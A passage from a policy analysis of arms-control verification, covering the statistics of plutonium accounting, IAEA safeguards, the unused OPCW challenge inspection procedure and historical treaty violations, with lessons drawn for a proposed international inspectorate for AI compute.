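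Dividing 246 kg by 3.29 gives a standard error of about 75 kg, which puts the alarm line at 123 kg. A theft of 8 kg shifts the expected MUF by 8/75, or 0.11 standard errors. A random error would then trigger an alarm if it exceeded 1.645 − 0.11, or about 1.54 standard errors. The probability of that is 6%, compared with 5% if nothing had been stolen.

| Plutonium removed over a year | Significant quantities | Detection probability with 5% false alarms | Detection probability with 1% false alarms |
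|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% | 4% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% | 10% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 69% | 43% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% | 83% |

An alarm is therefore barely more likely after the theft of a single bomb's worth of plutonium than without a theft, and the absence of an alarm is almost no reassurance. Lyman suggests that the world should tolerate more false alarms, as travellers do at airports, but that would not help much at this plant. Even if the IAEA accepted a false alarm one year in five, it would catch a theft of 8 kg only 23% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate would require measurements about 30 times as precise. The IAEA set its expected uncertainties in the 1970s from operating experience, and its 2022 glossary still lists 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

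The difficulty arises because measurement error grows with the size of the plant, while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same. Losses are much easier to detect at smaller plants. A plant that processed 20 tonnes a year with the same 1% uncertainty would have a standard error of about 2 kg, so its accounts could reliably reveal the loss of a significant quantity. Any accounts kept on this principle, including those proposed for AI chips, would become less sensitive in the same way as they grew.

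Taking stock more often has a similar effect. About 144 kg of plutonium passes through the large plant in a week, so a 1% error is 1.4 kg, and a sudden theft of 8 kg would stand out. Miller showed that weekly stocktakes could meet the goal for sudden thefts. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate the material in pipes and tanks while the plant is running. Kuperman and colleagues report that one system designed to do this at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%.

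Frequent balances are also weaker against a slow theft. Someone who took 150 g a week would need a year to collect 8 kg, and no single week's accounts would look odd. Adding up the weekly balances helps against random errors, but if a miscalibrated instrument causes the same 1% error every week, the total error is still the original 75 kg.

### Gaps at real plants

Kuperman and colleagues collected cases in which plants in Japan, Britain and France could not account for large amounts of plutonium. The IAEA safeguarded the Japanese plants. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, safeguarded the British and French plants, and in Britain it worked to the same one-month detection goal.

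| Plant | Gap in plutonium accounts | Significant quantities | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 69 kg by 1994 | 8.6 | Grew from 1988; below 10 kg in November 1996 |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg, later revised to 59 kg | 26, later 7 | Built up from 1977; Japan disclosed it in 2003 |
| Sellafield site, Britain | 29.6 kg | 3.7 | Appeared in a 2005 audit |
| Thorp reprocessing plant, Sellafield | 190 kg leaked from a pipe | 24 | Unnoticed for eight months, to March 2005 |
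| Cadarache fuel plant, France | Operator expected 8 kg; officials later projected 39 kg | 1, later 4.9 | Emerged in 2009, five years after closure |

None of these cases shows that anyone stole plutonium. At the Tokai fuel plant, powder had stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator and Los Alamos developed an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its results were uncertain by about 15%, or about 10 kg of the 69 kg missing. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a bomb's worth. The agency wanted the boxes cut open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. An innocent explanation was available from the start, but checking it took more than two years, when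 the timeliness goal was one month.

The Tokai reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts had a different weakness, because operators can only estimate how much plutonium used fuel contains before they dissolve it. When Japan revised the gap in them from 206 kg to 59 kg, it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, since plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

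The Thorp leak is the closest case to a test of accounting with a known answer, because investigators later established how much had escaped. Accounting gave the first warning, when staff compared shipments with receipts, while several safety detectors were out of order. But the loss amounted to 24 significant quantities and took eight months to attract attention, although the company and Euratom had described the plant in 2001 as having near-real-time accounting. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, whereas someone removing plutonium on purpose would probably have altered the records or chosen a place where measurements were poor.

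Kuperman and colleagues chose these cases to show failures, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often accounts go wrong across the roughly 25 plants of this kind operating in 2014. In one much less serious case, the IAEA found a discrepancy of 19.8 kg at an Iranian laboratory in 2011, which was still partly unresolved in early 2013. The material was natural uranium, of which a significant quantity is 10 tonnes, so the gap was about 0.2% of a bomb's worth and mattered mainly as a clue to past experiments.

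### Did the IAEA lower its goals to fit its instruments?

The 1970s advisory group recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with false alarms below 5%. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not achieve this at large plants and introduced an "accountancy verification goal" based on what existing instruments could detect. At one plant, the goal became detecting a loss of 246 kg, although 8 kg is enough for a bomb. Kuperman and colleagues accuse the agency of lowering the standard until its safeguards could meet it. A checker that bases its goals on what it can already detect will usually meet them, so outsiders learn little about the risk from hearing that it did.

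The charge is fair for the IAEA's earlier practice but weaker for its later practice. Lyman, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, had reported in 2005 that the IAEA apparently no longer used the relaxed goal, which does not appear in its 1991 inspection criteria. He suggests that the agency may have wanted either to tighten its standards or to hide how poorly accounting performed. Dropping the relaxed goal did not improve the measurements. Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal of one significant quantity.

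Critics and the IAEA therefore largely agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what to do. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that if an undetected loss is unacceptable, governments should not permit new plants of this kind until safeguards can meet their stated goals. The IAEA instead adds other kinds of evidence.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they can return a year later and check the seal instead of measuring the contents again. Some seals use a loop of optical fibre and record every opening electronically. Cameras and radiation detectors show whether anything has moved in a room or through a doorway since the last visit. As a plant handles more plutonium, its accounts become too inaccurate to meet the detection goals, but these devices remain as accurate as before.

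Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover the tangle of pipes, pumps and tanks that makes up much of a reprocessing plant. When a seal breaks or a camera stops recording, the IAEA measures the material again, which in a large liquid plant has the same measurement error as before.

Surprise visits stop an operator from tidying up before an inspection. Under "mailbox" schemes, the operator regularly submits time-stamped records, which it cannot later withdraw, before knowing whether anyone will check them. Inspectors then arrive at random to compare the records with what they find on site. A visit's usefulness depends on how long the evidence lasts. If signs of misuse remain for a week and inspectors come on one random day in every four weeks, they have about a 25% chance of arriving in time. If they recognise the signs 80% of the time, the detection probability is about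 20%.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) reports that at the end of 2013 the agency had 278 remotely monitored camera and radiation systems at 123 facilities. It ran short-notice inspection schemes at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50.

At a large plant, detection depends mostly on these measures. If accounting has a 6% chance of catching the theft of a bomb's worth of material and everything else together has an independent 50% chance, the total is 53%. The 50% is only an illustration, and no simple formula gives the real number, because it depends on which route the thief chooses and whether a camera covers it. Johnson wanted additional checks at Rokkasho for this reason, many of them during random visits, but Kuperman and colleagues reported in 2014 that the plant did not yet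 have them. They also criticised the decision to make the IAEA share a laboratory there with the operator, which could allow tampering with samples.

### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA's broadest answer is to assess a state's nuclear activities as a whole rather than plant by plant. A state that steals plutonium compounds must still convert them to metal somewhere to make a bomb. Under the agency's state-level concept, analysts map every technically plausible route to a significant quantity and set a detection objective for each step. One route might begin with used fuel taken from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing in a research laboratory and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors could catch the violation at any of these steps. If the steps had independent detection probabilities of 6%, 30% and 30%, the chance of detecting at least one would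 be 54%.

Analysts then tailor inspections to the country based on six factors, including its nuclear industry, its legal agreements and its record of cooperation. The IAEA excludes political considerations and does not try to judge whether a state intends to cheat. Tailoring inspections partly answers Carl Bennett's complaint about technical solutions to political problems, since the agency no longer has to inspect every country in the same way. But it still leaves out the payoffs that determine how much detection is enough in an inspection game.

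The change also affects the kind of conclusion inspectors can reach. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes how the agency added procedures with qualitative results to its older, mostly quantitative ones. Analysts look for any sign of a violation across inspection results, open sources and other information, and may conclude that the state is complying if they find none. That conclusion is more reassuring the more likely a violation would have been to leave a sign they could see. Nobody can calculate that likelihood the way inspectors can for a sample of containers, so a state-level conclusion cannot be compared directly with a deterrence threshold.

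In 2014 the IAEA was applying tailored approaches in 53 states. All of them had accepted its stronger 1997 rules, and the agency had concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. It said accounting would remain "at the core" of safeguards, but in these states it may inspect declared plants less intensively and allow longer deadlines, because it expects to notice the hidden facilities needed to finish a bomb.

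Kuperman and colleagues object that this works only if the agency finds every secret plant and stolen material never goes to a second country for processing, and that states have hidden such plants before. Lyman adds that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the 1997 rules could not guarantee finding all undeclared activities. The arrangement also makes the checks less independent than the 54% calculation assumes, because if the agency wrongly concludes that a state has no hidden facilities, it will also check the declared plants less closely.

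## The record of challenge inspections and other on-site access

Routine inspections go to sites that states have declared, so some treaties also let inspectors visit undeclared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has one of the strongest such procedures, called a challenge inspection. Any member that suspects another of violating the convention can have international inspectors sent to any site in that country at short notice. Members have accused each other of violations for more than 25 years, but no request for a challenge inspection had become public by late 2026.

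### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections are in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The accusing state sends its request to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, and to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states. The request must identify the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the concern. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that the accuser must try every form of consultation first. The treaty does not require this, and says only that states "should, whenever possible" do so.

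The council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and an absence has the same effect as a vote to go ahead. So one powerful ally can't protect an accused state with a veto, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council could. Tucker (2002) calls a successful block extremely unlikely in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, which records a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries.

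If the request stands, the OPCW sends a team that includes no nationals of either state. The accuser may also send an observer. For an undeclared site, the accused state then has to meet these deadlines:

| Hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The state learns which site the inspectors want |
| 12 after | It begins logging the vehicles that leave the site |
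| 24 after | It accepts the accuser's boundary for the site or proposes another |
| 36 after | It brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they start watching the exits |
| 108 after | It lets them inside |

A state that uses all the time available can therefore keep inspectors away from the exits for 48 hours after learning which site they want to inspect, and out of the buildings for 120 hours. The state has to log the traffic itself for part of that time, but according to Tucker the OPCW gives such logs no credibility. Even when inspectors are watching the exits, they are not allowed to search private cars or people leaving. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles drove out, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. A violator could remove paperwork in a private car or on foot, though it could hardly remove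 a reactor vessel that way.

The perimeter determines where inspectors can demand access. Greengarden expected Syria to respond to any inspection request by proposing a much smaller perimeter. The treaty forbids this by requiring any alternative perimeter to include the whole area the accuser requested. The inspected state can still gain by proposing a larger area, which keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings at first and gives the state more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the state's proposed perimeter becomes final.

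Once inspectors are inside, the state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons under rules called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings to enter instead of opening them all. If they may enter 5 of 20 buildings and only one contains evidence, inspectors without a tip have a 25% chance of choosing it.

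In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withholds is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Britain tested these rules in trial inspections at its own government sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that some form of access had proved possible in every building, however sensitive.

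The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. Tucker reports an OPCW estimate that a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples in that time. Language can also limit inspectors. In a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard.

The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and shows the accused state a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The team reports what it found and how far the state cooperated. The Executive Council then decides whether the state broke the treaty, and considers whether the accuser abused the procedure and should bear some of the cost.

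### Why accusers have not asked for inspections

When Tucker's workshop met, the treaty was five years old and nobody had requested a challenge inspection. Any later request would have been hard to keep secret, because it would have gone to all 41 council members and the workshop's participants expected such information to leak.

Two cases help test the usual explanations. The United States has publicly accused Iran of keeping a chemical weapons programme since at least 2000. In Syria, a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, without first requesting a challenge inspection of any of them.

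**Damage to relations.** A formal accusation can damage relations between two states. This may explain why states don't challenge their friends or trading partners, but it doesn't explain the cases of Iran and Syria. The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018) reports that the US envoy openly accused Iran at an OPCW meeting of failing to declare a plant for filling aerial bombs. Fear of damaging relations presumably didn't deter a government that was willing to bomb Syria.

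Weak evidence can discourage a state from requesting a challenge inspection. The treaty requires only a concern about compliance, not proof, but the accuser has to name a site, and intelligence that a programme exists may not show where it is. That could have been the difficulty with Iran, but it wasn't with Syria, where the three governments were confident enough to fire 76 missiles at one research centre, Barzah, near Damascus.

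**Fear of a clean result.** OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice in 2017 under a separate arrangement and found no banned chemicals or suspicious activity. Greengarden points out that Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit and that the inspectors did not see every area. Even so, another clean result would have embarrassed the accusers. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, warned that if inspectors went to Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the OPCW.

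Suppose an accuser is 80% sure that a site is breaking the rules, and an inspection would find evidence of a real violation 60% of the time. A clean inspection should then reduce the accuser's confidence only to about 62%, but much of the public would treat it as proof of innocence. Fear of that reaction could also have discouraged a request against Iran, because a search that found nothing would have undermined an accusation that Washington had repeated for years.

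The accused state could **retaliate** by demanding an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden replies that the Executive Council would probably block such a request as frivolous. But blocking it would take 31 votes, the same number that makes an honest request so hard to block, and Syria would have needed only a modest number of sympathetic or absent members to prevent that. The United States had sensitive military sites to protect in both cases, so fear of retaliation remains a possible explanation for each, although the country had already practised hosting such inspections.

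**Exposure of secrets.** Tucker suspected that Washington didn't want to reveal its intelligence about Iran. An accuser doesn't have to name its sources, but inspectors need fairly precise information to search well, and those details can give a source away. This explanation fits Iran much better than Syria. Victims and witnesses had posted thousands of videos of attacks in Syria, and the airstrikes revealed which sites the three governments suspected.

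Syria also differed from Iran in that inspectors had other means of access. In 2013 the UN Security Council required Syria to give them immediate access to any site. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, list the special bodies that followed: one to establish whether attacks had happened, another to examine gaps in Syria's declaration and two more, in succession, to identify the attackers. A challenge inspection would have added monitoring of the site's exits and an observer from the accusing state, but with these bodies in place, governments had less reason to try an untested procedure.

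In 2018, after accusing Russia of involvement in the nerve agent attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used. By 2021 it had not formally used any of the treaty's procedures for resolving doubts about another member. The laboratory result carried little risk of embarrassment because Britain already had the samples.

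Fear of a clean result best fits the cases of both Iran and Syria, though fear of exposing secrets is also plausible for Iran. This is an inference from what governments did, and their internal records could show that other reasons mattered more.

### Inspections that need no accuser

The IAEA can request a special inspection when ordinary access does not give it enough information. The agency makes the request itself, so no state has to accuse another. Even so, it has used this power only twice to investigate undeclared nuclear work. In 1992 Romania's new government invited inspectors to examine a plutonium experiment that the previous regime had concealed. In February 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

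The procedure therefore gained access only when the state wanted to be inspected. North Korea's refusal was still useful evidence, and a state that refuses a lawful request can no longer claim that nobody asked. In April 1993 the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

Under other arrangements, inspectors are routinely present. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned a class of missiles but allowed some factories that had made them to keep producing other missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors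 watched a plant in Utah in the same way.

Watching the gates in this way is called portal monitoring. Checking what leaves a factory is easier than checking everything that happens there. A missile is too large to leave in a private car, so inspectors could look for missiles at the exits without seeing most of the work inside. They would have learned nothing about missiles assembled at another factory. The method would be much weaker for an AI company, which can send a model out over a cable.

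The IAEA combines surprise with managed access at plants that enrich uranium with centrifuges. Operators want to hide the design of their machines, and inspectors want to know that nobody has rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. Under an approach that six countries with an interest in the technology worked out in the early 1980s, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year. The operator can keep them to an agreed route but must let them in within two hours, whereas a state facing a challenge inspection can have five days. Two hours is long enough to cover a sensitive machine but too short to undo a large change in the pipework.

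At some other plants, including those that make reactor fuel, the agency combines short-notice random inspections with the mailbox records described earlier.

| Arrangement | What leads to a visit | How often inspectors have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | An accusation by a member state | No public request by late 2026 |
| IAEA special inspection | Doubts that ordinary access cannot settle | Twice: Romania in 1992, and North Korea in 1993, which refused |
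| OPCW routine inspection | A declaration | About 6,600 times from April 1997 to October 2017 |
| INF portal monitoring | None needed, as inspectors stay at the gate | Continuously for 13 years at two factories |
| IAEA short-notice random inspection | A random schedule | Schemes at 46 facilities at the end of 2013 |
| IAEA access to centrifuge halls | The inspectors' choice of day, up to a yearly limit | Usually 4 to 12 times a year at a plant |

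Routine arrangements produce thousands of visits, while those that depend on suspicion produce almost none. Part of this difference is expected, since a backup measure should catch fewer cases than the ordinary checks. But there have been many more public accusations than requests for such visits. Tucker's participants also noticed that each year without a challenge inspection makes the first one seem more extraordinary, and so harder to request.

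### Triggering inspections automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for wider patterns in a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty creates, or an existing organisation.

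Among the treaties analysed, those between two states used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases and an organisation's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses that protect a state's right to watch with its own satellites and sensors were in two-party treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment.

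These numbers measure what treaties provide for, not how well the provisions worked. A treaty with a challenge inspection procedure that nobody uses still counts as having one. The samples are also small. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9% is at most four of them. If it is 2 out of 41, one more case would reduce the difference between the two groups from tenfold to about six and a half times. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its published findings do not include results on challenge inspections.

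Drawing on this history, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI that would continuously monitor evidence such as power use and chip exports. Routine visits to the most important facilities would continue, and states could still ask for inspections. An anomaly in the computing data would also trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another. They argue that this is needed because states tend not to use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful patron. Syria, backed by Russia, fits that description, but the published numbers are not a test of the claim. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a patron can make an accusation damaging to the accuser but can't veto the inspection.

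The IAEA's experience with special inspections is a better argument for an automatic trigger. Letting agency officials decide instead of states did not make inspections frequent, because the officials still had to judge whether a suspicion was worth a confrontation. An automatic rule would remove that decision as well.

False alarms would even help in one respect, because honest companies would be inspected too, so an inspection would not imply guilt. An inspectorate the size of the OPCW's could also handle the extra visits. If monitors checked 200 data centres every month and each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would cause about 24 unnecessary inspections a year. The OPCW averaged more than 300 routine inspections a year in its first two decades.

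But an automatic trigger responds only to what the monitors measure. A developer who learns the threshold can stay just below it, and a data centre missing from the monitoring system may not set it off. Governments would also still have political disputes over where to set the threshold and whether a particular alarm was an equipment fault. The graded responses described earlier would help, because an alarm would automatically trigger a request for an explanation before any visit.

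Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify two further difficulties for AI inspectors. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors would also be expensive to retain. Those at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million.

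### What still operates in 2026

Inspections under the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended. Those under the INF Treaty finished in 2001, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Under New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, each side could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without having to accuse the other of a violation. The two countries carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A routine right to inspect can therefore also fall out of use if the parties stop cooperating.

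The large international inspectorates are still operating. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The OPCW still inspects declared chemical sites and has returned to Syria, where rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government took over. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first destruction work there since 2014. Funding is a new concern, and Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

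### Did the unused procedure fail or deter?

The lack of requests for challenge inspections may mean that the right to request them has deterred cheating. Iran's *Challenge Inspection and Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a paper for other members of the chemical weapons treaty, goes further and takes the lack of requests as a sign that ordinary consultation is effective. Iran has an obvious interest in this reading, since the United States has accused it more persistently than any other country. At the time of Tucker's workshop, some officials and analysts feared instead that the procedure would lose its power to deter if nobody used it.

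Deterrence depends on every step from suspicion to discovery. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some government suspects the right site, a 10% chance that it then requests an inspection, and a 60% chance that the inspection finds evidence. The chance of catching the violation this way is 40% × 10% × 60%, or 2.4%. If governments requested inspections in half of such cases, it would rise to 12%, enough to deter a state whose loss if caught is nine times its gain from cheating. Better instruments alone could raise it to at most 4%, because governments would still request inspections in only 10% of such cases.

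Public accusations give some idea of how often governments request a challenge inspection after accusing another state. No request is known to have followed at least four of them, made by the United States against Iran, by Cuba against the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, by Western governments against Syria, and by Britain against Russia. Four in a row without a request would happen only about 6% of the time if governments followed up half of their accusations, and 66% of the time if they followed up one in ten. This is only a rough guide, because the accusations differ in strength and some accusers may have doubted their own case, but it suggests that a violator had little reason to expect a challenge inspection. More accusations followed in February 2026, when FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page from a Washington think tank that campaigns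 for tough policies on Iran, carried a call to investigate whether Iran had used chemical weapons on protesters.

Syria is the clearest evidence against the deterrence reading. It joined the treaty in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. After 11 years of questions, the OPCW (2024) still could not treat Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. In 2026, with the new government's consent, inspectors visited a location with undeclared items, which they had learned about from the former regime's chemical weapons experts (OPCW, 2026).

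Assad's cheating doesn't settle whether the chance of inspection deters other members. He was fighting to stay in power, so he had unusually much to gain from cheating, and the same chance might have deterred a government with less at stake. A state that considered building a secret chemical plant and decided against it would leave little public trace.

The records of former weapons programmes could show which of the two readings is right. If the procedure deterred cheating, some officials should have mentioned it when they cancelled a project or chose not to start one. If it only changed how they cheated, they should have preferred small operations that they could pack up in the five days before inspectors get in. If it did neither, planners would have had no reason to discuss it. The new Syrian government has access to people who can answer this for at least one programme.

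Governments could also gather evidence by requesting challenge inspections. Tucker's participants thought one or two a year would be healthy. Regular inspections would show whether states open their sites on time and whether inspectors can find anything within 84 hours. A series of clean results would be hard to interpret if the accusers chose weak cases, but a refusal or a discovery would be informative straight away.

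## How states have evaded treaties, and what exposed them

No state has yet faced a challenge inspection, so evidence about what catches a cheating government must come from violations discovered in other ways. Six well-documented violations involve nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and one type of missile. They lasted from a few months to about 17 years before anyone exposed them.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

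Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. It declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors checked them about twice a year and found nothing wrong. From the early 1980s, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. The rest took place at sites the IAEA did not know about.

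Iraq's nuclear programme ran for about nine years and stopped only because the country invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. An Iraqi defector told American officials about Iraq's uranium enrichment. In June, inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. In July, Iraq admitted that it had enriched uranium, and inspectors then destroyed the remaining equipment.

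Four years later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, and Iraq disclosed that it had also planned to make one bomb quickly from the declared reactor fuel. It started preparing after invading Kuwait, but the bombing of January 1991 interrupted the work.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The convention has no inspectors and did not require members to declare their laboratories. In the 1980s members agreed to exchange reports on some laboratories, and the Soviet Union used these exchanges to present its work as defensive or civilian. It was running the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, and hid it behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat.

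An early clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military plant, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The programme continued for another ten years before Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia agreed to further visits but never opened its main military biological sites.

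### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. That May, it declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. It had actually separated plutonium several times, and nobody outside the country knows how much it had.

Inspectors exposed this false declaration within a few months. They took samples at the plant and found that the plutonium and the waste did not match North Korea's account of a single run. American satellite photographs also showed what appeared to be two hidden waste stores, which the IAEA asked to see in its special inspection request. After North Korea refused, the United States negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, and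 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. New members must declare any chemical weapons they hold and any they have produced since 1946, as War on the Rocks' *Confrontation at the OPCW* explains. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* called Syria's declaration a third larger than assumed, which may have made it look candid. The OPCW later confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed, as had all the declared chemicals that left the country.

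OPCW staff began finding gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration in 2014. They went on to list 26 problems and had settled only 7 of them by May 2026. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and more than 100 others may also have been involved.

Inspectors therefore knew within about a year that something was missing, but needed more than a decade to find a large hidden stock. In May 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the new government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Even with this help, gaps will probably remain. Investigators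 are examining how 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo, and Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today, in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible.

### Iran's undeclared nuclear sites

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and later declared a research reactor, a nuclear power station and other sites, but not its work on enrichment. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that the government was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. It is unclear whether the group's information came from insiders or from a foreign intelligence service. In 2003 Iran admitted that it had been developing enrichment centrifuges for 18 years.

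Iran violated its agreement with the IAEA by conducting undeclared experiments with nuclear material. Building the plant at Natanz was not clearly a violation, because the agreement at the time required Iran to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe the IAEA inspections, report to the Security Council and sanctions that followed, and then the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

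A second set of sites became known much later. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there from early November. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and still found particles of processed uranium. In 2020 they found more at Varamin, even though the IAEA believes Iran demolished most of the buildings there in 2004, after running a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003. But Iran had cleared and levelled Lavisan-Shian much more thoroughly, and the IAEA decided that another visit there would be pointless.

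The IAEA concluded in May 2025 that three Iranian sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Iran denies this, and its Permanent Mission in Vienna stresses in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran had diverted material to military use. In June 2025, the IAEA's governing board nevertheless found Iran in breach of its obligations.

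### Russia's missile under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia said its 9M729 cruise missile could fly only 480 km and was therefore legal. The United States concluded it could fly much further. American officials said Russia had disguised this by testing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one.

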